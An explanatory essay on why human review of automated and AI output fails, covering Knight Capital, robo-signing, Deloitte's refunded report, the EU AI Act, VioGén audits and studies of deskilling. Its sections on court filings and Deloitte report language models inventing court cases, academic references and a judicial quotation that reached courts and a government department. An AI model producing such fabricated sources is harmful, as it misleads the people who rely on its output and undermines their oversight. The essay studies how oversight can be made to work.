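Even software that isn't random can get past a firm's controls. In 2012 an incomplete update to an ordinary program nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the failure happened.

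Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old switch. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

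When the market opened on August 1, orders with the reused switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades of over 397 million shares. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

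The new code worked, but one server wasn't running it, so better testing of that code wouldn't have prevented Knight's failure. A supplier's unannounced update similarly leaves a bank using a different version from the one it tested. Knight's router would probably fall outside the 2026 guidance, which excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. This supports the OCC's view that the consequences of a failure matter more than how advanced the software is.

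The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. An automatic stop would also have helped. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, and technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

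Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data in live trading. The firm fixed that fault but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### Alerts that are nearly always false

On the morning of the failure, before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

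Banks use software to flag payments that might involve money laundering or breach sanctions. An analyst has to read each alert and either dismiss it or pass it on for investigation. Industry estimates commonly put the share of false alarms above 90 percent. This can happen even with good software, because so few payments are criminal. If 100 payments in a million are criminal, and the software flags 95 of them along with 1 percent of the legitimate ones, it produces about 10,100 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred is real.

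In the baggage-screening experiment described earlier, when targets appeared in one image out of a hundred, volunteers missed 30 percent of them. A validator who tested only the bank's software would report that it catches 95 of the 100 criminal payments, but if analysts missed 30 percent of those 95, they would stop about 67.

A less sensitive filter might work better. If a stricter setting flagged only 85 of the criminal payments but just 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones, about one alert in thirteen would be for a criminal payment. If analysts then missed 16 percent of those, as the volunteers did when one image in ten contained a target, they would stop about 71 criminal payments while reading roughly a ninth as many alerts as with the more sensitive setting. Reading a payment record is different from searching an image, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. To find out how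 many criminal payments it stops, a bank has to test the analysts together with the software, for instance by planting known cases among the alerts.

### Examining and overriding the model

The same applies to loan officers and other employees who use a model's results. Callen Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, studied investment bankers and found that some examined how their analytical tools produced results while others treated the tools as black boxes. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies count on users to question surprising results and hope this feedback will improve the model. Users who have never examined how a tool works are less likely to notice when a result is surprising. A formal validation may even discourage them from examining the tool, since they can assume that the experts already have.

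Users can also improve on a validated model. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a field experiment in which only some lenders could adjust an AI system's credit recommendations. This discretion improved lending results. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, by contrast, made worse decisions when they departed from the better tool's recommendations. One possible reason for the difference is that a lender may know things about a borrower that aren't in the data, while the recruiters had little information beyond the resume.

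A bank therefore can't decide whether to allow overrides by looking only at the model's accuracy. It could compare the results when officers followed the model with the results when they overrode it, but this works better for loans that officers granted against the model's advice. If an officer refuses a loan that the model favored, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

### What validation can promise

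Validating a default formula can guarantee that the same application will always get the same score, but not that the score is right. Validating a language model can at most give a range of error rates under stated conditions. If 20 of 1,000 test summaries contained serious errors, the bank could say that this version, with these instructions and applications like these, makes a serious error in between 1.3 and 3.1 percent of summaries. If any of these conditions changes, the range may no longer hold.

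A bank that processes 50,000 applications a year should then expect between about 650 and 1,500 summaries with serious errors, and the test can't show which ones. Loan officers would have to find them by comparing the summaries with the original applications.

The bank can at least use the range to judge whether that daily checking is worth the effort. If the catch rate and losses are the same as in the client-report example, a $5 check prevents an average loss of $10.40 at the low end of the range and $24.80 at the high end, so the bank should keep checking either way. But if the officers stop comparing summaries with applications, nearly all of those 650 to 1,500 errors will reach the loan decisions, even though the bank validated the model properly.

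## Signing for the result: what a signature still certifies

A loan officer still signs each decision, however well the bank validated its model. People who see the signature later take it as evidence that somebody looked for errors, and it shows who is responsible if the decision was wrong. An officer who signs without opening the application is just as responsible for the loan as one who studied it for half an hour, and nobody can tell from the signatures which of them checked.

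Responsibility gives people a reason to check, but often a weak one. Suppose 2 percent of summaries contain a serious error, and a check catches 80 percent of these errors. The officer who signs loses a $1,000 bonus if an error is traced back to them, which happens with one in ten of the errors that get through. Checking a summary then saves the officer an average of $1.60 (0.02 × 0.8 × 0.1 × $1,000). If the check takes $5 worth of effort, an officer who thinks only about money will sign without it.

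### Procedures kept for appearances

Long before AI, sociologists noticed that organizations keep procedures with little connection to the work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many formal structures to satisfy the law, public opinion and important customers. These make an organization look responsible and protect it from claims of negligence, whether or not they improve the work. Enforcing them strictly could slow the work down or reveal that they don't function. Organizations therefore "decouple" them from the work, keeping the official procedure while people do the job in whatever way is practical.

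Unlike the practical drift that Snook described, decoupling need not be gradual. A decoupled sign-off may never have involved any checking. In that case, its catch rate would have been close to zero from the start, so the failure would not be oversight erosion.

Meyer and Rowan also explain why nobody finds out. People in such organizations assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and they avoid looking closely or overlook what seems odd. Inspecting a colleague's work hurts morale because it implies doubt, and it may turn up something embarrassing. This might be one reason so few firms count the errors their reviewers miss, even though rereading a sample of approved reports isn't expensive.

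They don't regard this good faith as fraud, because people who believe in the official picture often work hard behind the scenes to make it true. They expect decoupling mostly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, and less where customers can inspect the product, as with cars. The consulting firm's client can't easily inspect a claim about its market, so the firm is more like a school in this respect.

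Michael Power applied a similar idea to checking itself in *The Audit Society* (1997). He traced the enormous growth of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability, and he called audits "rituals of verification" in his subtitle. An auditor who examines whether a firm has a system of controls, such as a completed sign-off sheet for every report, may never examine the reports, so the firm can pass the audit by keeping its sheets complete.

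Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses the criticism that he had "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning he had picked cases where auditing had already become a ritual. Such cases can't show how often auditing becomes a ritual, and the disasters Vaughan and Snook studied have the same limitation.

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

The American "robo-signing" scandal of 2010, which did not involve AI, concerned affidavits, the sworn statements about loans that lenders filed in court. When homeowners stopped paying their mortgages, lenders in many states needed a court's permission to take the house, and they supported the request with an affidavit. Judges relied on it because the signer swore that they knew the facts personally.

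Jeffrey Stephan headed the document processing team at GMAC Mortgage, a subsidiary of Ally Financial. According to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*, he was supposed to read foreclosure documents for accuracy and legal justification. In June 2010 he testified in a Maine case that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 of them a month, and possibly 10,000. ProPublica, which collected the testimony, reports that neither he nor his team verified the information in them.

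A month has about 168 working hours. If Stephan had done nothing else, he would have had about 100 seconds for each document at 6,000 a month and 60 seconds at 10,000. If a proper check took 20 minutes, GMAC would have needed about 20 full-time employees to check 10,000 documents a month.

Stephan swore that he had personal knowledge of the facts and custody of the loan documents. He also signed without a notary present, although the affidavits were admissible only if a notary had witnessed the signature. Other lenders had similar arrangements. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified that she had no personal knowledge of the contents of the documents she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

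The practice came to light because a lawyer had a reason to ask about it and the legal power to do so. According to a press account quoted in emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?*, another lawyer had already questioned Stephan under oath, but a Maine lawyer named Cox wanted to go further. Cox questioned Stephan and, a few weeks later, identified in a court filing which of Stephan's sworn statements were untrue. The company then halted evictions in 23 states. Connecticut's attorney general called its conduct "a potential fraud on the court" (National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer*).

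GMAC described the problem as a procedural error. In a statement reproduced in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company said an internal review had found no factual misstatements about details such as loan balances and missed payments. Most of the affidavits may have been accurate, but Stephan couldn't have known that when he signed them, and a judge couldn't have told from his signature which ones were.

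Stephan was also following company policy, as the blog Musings of a Passing Stranger (2010) points out from his testimony. The courts understood that someone read the file before swearing to it, but at GMAC the routine was just to sign the form. The company kept the affidavit for the court's benefit but organized the work as ordinary paperwork, which is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

Even a fully attentive signer could not have checked a foreclosure file in a minute, so explanations based on attention aren't needed here. Stephan's case shows that workload alone can make a sign-off meaningless. It doesn't show a decline over time, because nobody seems to have measured how he worked in earlier years. AI can create the same overload by producing more documents for the same number of signers. If the consulting firm's reviewer needs half an hour per report, 25 reports a month take about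 12 hours and 75 take almost a full working week.

### Court cases that don't exist

In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry first. Some lawyers have nevertheless filed arguments citing court cases that a language model had invented, with plausible names and reference numbers.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about invented material of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. The total had reached 1,545 by June 4, 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 by October 10, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company.

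The database grew by about five cases a day in the first part of 2026 and at about the same rate over the summer. That is much faster than in 2025, when courts issued fewer than two such decisions a day on average, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

These totals don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. Charlotin, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, points out that the database covers only legal decisions and that the number of fake citations in filings is necessarily larger. The database also includes people who had no lawyer. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, left them out of its analysis of the data.

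A lawyer is in a much better position than Stephan was. An invented case is one of the easiest errors to check for, because the lawyer only has to look it up. If each lookup takes two minutes, checking a filing with 30 citations takes an hour. The lawyer also has full authority to delete any citation. A fake citation that gets through was most likely never checked.

Some lawyers probably stop checking because they have had only good results so far. If a model invents a case in one filing out of 50, a lawyer has an even chance of using it for 34 filings without getting an invented case.

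Courts have started to specify more precisely what a signature certifies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one US state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers then know exactly what to look up, and they can less easily claim later that they thought their signature meant something else. But Stephan's affidavits were also specific, and that did not stop him from signing them.

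How the lawyer looks the case up also matters. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists by opening the judgment, but an answer from a second AI system would itself need checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found invented or wrong answers in 17 to 33 percent of responses from legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering, though current tools may do better.

### Deloitte's refund

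In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The department published the report in July 2025. It contained three academic references that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

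The academic Christopher Rudge identified the errors (Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025)). Emails released by the department, DEWR, show a deputy secretary passing on a journalist's questions about the report and asking Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. In early October, the department replaced the report with a version that left out more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte admitted using AI and refunded just over A$97,000 (according to CFO Dive), about 22 percent of the price.

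Deloitte already had a rule for checking work. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for its staff's failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". Its chief executive signed the letter, which doesn't identify who approved the report or which step staff skipped.

The department also missed the errors, even though it paid for the report and published it on its own website. A reference to a nonexistent article looks like any other reference until somebody tries to find the article. Meyer and Rowan would probably add that a client who hires a well-known firm is partly paying not to have to inspect the work.

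Deloitte's sign-off failed completely as a check for errors, but it worked fairly well as a way of assigning responsibility. The department knew whom to ask for an explanation, and it got an apology and some money back, neither of which it would have got from a language model. This happened only because an outsider read the footnotes.

### What European law asks of the person in charge

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or banks use to assess credit. Under *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

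For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt if the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July, so as of December 2026 nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review explains that the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

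Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and knowing about automation bias does little to protect people from it. The participants in the flight simulator knew about the automation's faults, and many still became complacent.

Data protection law deals with empty signatures more directly. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and under EU guidelines from 2018, an organization can't avoid these restrictions by "fabricating human involvement". The Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* explains that a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's results without actually influencing them. On that reading, the German bank's loan decisions were solely automated, even though loan officers explained them to customers. It is harder to prove that an official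 who could have overruled the system never really considered doing so.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. In his view, people can't do what the policies expect of them, so flawed algorithms remain unfixed. The policies also make these algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge. The agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

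The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples of the problem in its brief *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many sent them out without proper review because management rewarded volume.

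These overseers lacked time, training or permission, all of which an employer can provide. So Green's claim that people can't do the task is too strong as a general rule. The chest radiologists in the American hospital questioned their AI tool for years, and they had good evidence to examine and apparently enough time. But few workplaces offer those conditions, and a law that only requires a human overseer doesn't create them.

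One reply to Green is that oversight should be a duty of the institution. The EDPS brief describes Johann Laux's (2023) proposal for "institutionalised distrust", a set of safeguards designed for overseers who may be biased or mistaken. For example, an organization would rotate its overseers, have several people make decisions together, let affected people go to court, and test how well its oversight works and publish the results.

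The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns much of this into practical measures for EU institutions. It suggests measuring the share of errors that overseers detect, testing them with simulated anomalies, and capping the number of cases per shift, which would have ruled out Stephan's workload. It also recommends reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated, which especially matters for a rented language model.

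Green and his critics agree on more than it first seems. Like them, he wants to shift the burden from individual overseers to institutions, and he would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. The EDPS agrees that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm shouldn't be in use. The main difference is that Green's proposal would stop an agency from going ahead if its oversight failed a test, while the checklist is a self-assessment tool with no penalties.

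A self-assessment can easily become one of Power's rituals. An institution could tick the box for planted anomalies after planting a few that nobody could miss. Still, a measured detection rate is harder to fake than a signed form, because someone can ask to see the anomalies.

Institutional safeguards also depend on the institution's priorities. The European Commission's research center ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Overseers followed discriminatory recommendations as readily as fair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A second overseer from the same company might simply share those priorities.

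### Agreeing with the score 95 percent of the time

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. According to the EDPS brief, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. Like the approval rates in software development, this figure is ambiguous and doesn't establish that officers had stopped thinking.

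Suppose three police forces each handle 1,000 cases, and each case is scored either "high" or "low", so changing a wrong score always makes it right. In each force, officers change 50 scores and accept the other 950.

| Police force | Wrong scores before review | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores made wrong | Wrong scores after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful officers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
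| Good system, officers who change scores at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 95 |
| Poor system, officers who catch only the obvious errors | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

An auditor who saw only the agreement rate couldn't tell the three forces apart, because all of them agree with the system 95 percent of the time. But their catch rates are 100, 5 and 25 percent. In the second force, the officers make the results worse, and the victims would be safer if the officers signed everything unread. The third force improves the results but still misses three quarters of the errors.

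Setting a target for overrides wouldn't help, since officers could meet it by changing scores at random. The auditor has to know which scores were wrong, which is difficult when they predict violence. An attack on a woman with a low score reveals an error, but if a woman with a high score is not attacked, the score may have been wrong or police protection may have worked. Having officers record their own assessment before they see the score would partly solve this. The auditor could then see how often the score changes their minds, and independent experts could reread the cases where the score and the officer's first assessment differed.

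### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Elish, a researcher quoted in the EDPS brief, argues that people who oversee automated systems often serve as "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the system.

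In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber's system didn't do enough to make sure she was paying attention. Elish points out that people are bad at suddenly taking over in an emergency. The driver was at fault for watching television, but Uber could have predicted that some driver would stop watching the road after enough uneventful hours.

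Elish's argument only partly fits the robo-signing affair. Stephan became known nationally as "the robo-signer", although he had followed company policy and somebody at GMAC had allowed one person to sign thousands of affidavits a month. But he had also sworn to things he knew he hadn't checked. The argument fits lawyers who cited invented cases even less well, because they could look up each case and had the authority to remove it.

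At Deloitte, the blame went to the firm. Its chief executive apologized on its behalf, and the letter doesn't single out an employee. One reason may be that the department had a contract with a company, whereas a court receives an affidavit from a person. Requiring an individual's name on every AI output may make it easier to blame that person later.

The EDPS recommends that after a failure, an organization should ask why the overseer had more alerts than anyone could manage, instead of why the overseer missed one. At the consulting firm, this would mean looking at workload before reprimanding anyone. If a manager requires a reviewer to sign 75 reports a month and the reviewer has time to read only 25, the manager shares responsibility for the unread ones, even though only the reviewer's name is on them.

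## How reviewers lose the skills that checking needs

Cutting a reviewer's load from 75 reports to 25 gives them time to read each one, but this helps only if they can still recognize a mistake. Someone who has written client reports for years knows that a small shop's sales rarely double in a month. Someone who only approves a model's drafts may slowly lose that knowledge, or never acquire it.

### Bainbridge's argument

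*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers automate the ordinary cases, which they know how to specify, and leave the operator to watch the computer and handle the rare, difficult ones.

Before automation, operators could manage difficult cases because they controlled the plant every day and knew how it responded. Bainbridge argues that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and that the less they use it, the harder it is to recall. An experienced operator who has only watched the plant for some years may no longer be skilled at running it. Yet operators have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. Because the most successful automated systems rarely need operators to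 step in, they may need the greatest investment in training.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A developer who reviews a pull request from an agent that worked overnight has similar catching up to do.

A plant operator may have only seconds to react, while someone reviewing a client report has time to look things up or ask a colleague. But a failing plant usually sets off an alarm, and nothing alerts the reviewer to a wrong figure, so the reviewer needs skill just to notice the problem.

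Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. This suggests three kinds of loss. Experts can lose a skill they no longer practice, beginners may never gain it, and an organization can end up with nobody who knows how to do the work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that an expert's decline is the easiest to detect, because earlier assessments show what the expert could once do.

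### Do experienced doctors get worse?

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals routinely measure the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen, but it was switched on only on certain days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, found adenomas or cancers in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4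 percent). The true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centers to take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the study's second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, also below the original rate, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients would lower both rates, whereas doctors who had only come to depend on the AI should have done better when they had it.

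Detection rates fell the most at the centers where they had been highest, which tends to happen when an ordinary period follows an unusually good one. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and in a later reply to critics they described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less during AI-assisted colonoscopy. If doctors had started waiting for the software to point things out, they might recover quickly once they broke the habit.

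A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across, so the percentages below can be compared within each row but not between the two studies.

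| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss once the AI was removed. But the doctors had many months of extra practice by then, which could have hidden some loss.

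Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. Their measure also excludes the smallest growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. And the trial's results for experienced doctors are compatible with a modest loss, from 28 to about 23 percent.

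*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in the three years after a Japanese center installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI held steady, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving. But the experience doctors gained in that time could again have offset some loss of skill. The evidence that experts lose skill is therefore weaker than the attention paid to the Polish study suggests.

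According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Reviewing a report is more like diagnosing a failure than holding an aircraft level. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), workers also described getting less sharp at manual planning and quality checks, though people are not very reliable judges of their own skill.

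### Beginners who finish the task without learning it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with beginners. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so most were new to the library rather than to programming. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Both groups could search the web, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

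The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the part of the quiz closest to review. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors of their own, a median of three compared with one, and had to work out what had gone wrong. Beginners who make fewer mistakes because of an assistant may also get less practice at recognizing them.

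Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
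| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it didn't notably change scores, so effort alone didn't help. Asking for explanations may have helped, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The best result also comes from only two people. The experiment is good evidence that access to AI reduced learning, but much weaker evidence about which habits protect learning.

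Other experiments suggest something similar. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they used an AI assistant later performed almost as well without the assistant as people who had never had one.

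Shen and Tamkin's participants spent about an hour on the study, were told to work as fast as they could, and didn't need Trio for their jobs. A junior developer who uses the same library for two years has many more chances to learn it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant, though, and expect agents to harm learning more because agents leave people with even less to do. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

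An employer may not notice that beginners aren't learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work when only one has gained the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly argues that data on AI use mostly show people using skills they already have.

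Firms may also train fewer beginners. Agents can do many of the simple drafts and small fixes that junior employees used to learn from, so firms have less reason to hire beginners. Suppose it takes five years to become a competent reviewer. A firm that stopped hiring beginners in 2026 would still gain new reviewers from its earlier hires until 2030, and would notice the shortage only in 2031.

### When nobody does the work anymore

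An organization can lose a skill when the employees who have it leave, even if none of them forgets it. This happened to the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, which needed to make a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors quoted by Fox News, found that the agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s and that almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left. This helped delay the refurbishment by more than a year. Automation can cause the same kind of loss by removing the need for anyone to practice the work, though it played no part in this case.

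Better records help, but people don't write down everything they know. At the consulting firm, analysts might know that one client always records returned goods a month late, and correct for it without thinking. A model that takes over the drafting may not make this correction. Once the last of those analysts leaves, the reviewer has no way of knowing that the sales figures need adjusting. Nelson and Winter's idea of routines as memory would predict this loss of knowledge.

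A closer parallel is an IT service firm whose managers dropped software that handled fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and machines. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied the firm in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. The software had seemed to work well, but according to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the accountants couldn't do the task without it, which caused major problems for clients.

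*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the case, describes complacency in both the workers and the organization. As people relied more on the software, they became less aware of what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and assessed its output less carefully. Workers and managers may both fail to notice that skills are being lost. Accountants who couldn't do the calculations themselves had probably been poor at checking them for some time, but nobody had to find out while the software was running.

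The case shows that an organization can lose a skill it still needs, but not how often that happens.

### Which skills reviewers still need

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". This general claim goes further than the evidence, because the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results and the programming experiment lasted about an hour. Losing a skill is also harmful only if people still need it.

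Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, says organizations have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation. The problem arises when workers are still accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". If AI looks for adenomas, a doctor might put less effort into scanning every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. They compare this shift to the effects of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

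Reviewing also takes different skills from doing the work. Someone can check a total against an invoice without being able to write the report, or look up a citation without being a good advocate. Omissions are harder to catch. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article offers no measurements of this, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' small experiment, knowing Python seemed to help people catch hidden defects, while experience with AI agents did not.

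Tools can replace some of this expertise. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check did far better than the human testers, so improving the software might achieve more than training everyone to read commands better. But somebody has to build the check and notice when it stops working, a problem Bainbridge also raised about alarm systems. A firm that relies on tools may need fewer people who understand the work in depth, but it would depend heavily on those few.

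Keeping reviewers skilled won't solve every problem either. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, the person monitoring it can't reliably tell which decisions to accept. If a model analyzes a client's market better than any analyst at the firm, even a reviewer who has lost no skill may be unable to judge its conclusions. The firm would then have to check them another way, such as by comparing the model's forecasts with later sales.

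### Telling harmless loss from harmful loss

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separately measuring doctors' performance with and without AI. To judge whether people can still oversee the AI, a workplace also has to measure how many of its errors they catch.

Suppose the consulting firm's analysts now take twice as long to write a report without the model as they did two years ago, but still catch 80 percent of the errors in the model's drafts. They have lost a skill that the firm needs only when the model is unavailable. If their catch rate has instead fallen to 50 percent, and the errors are as hard to find as before, the firm has a problem with its review, unless another check now stops the errors they miss.

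The firm would still need to find out why the catch rate had fallen. It could give the analysts some drafts they had wrongly approved, tell them each contains an error, and allow plenty of time. Analysts who then find the errors had probably stopped looking carefully. Those who still can't may lack the necessary knowledge, and reminding them to pay attention won't help.

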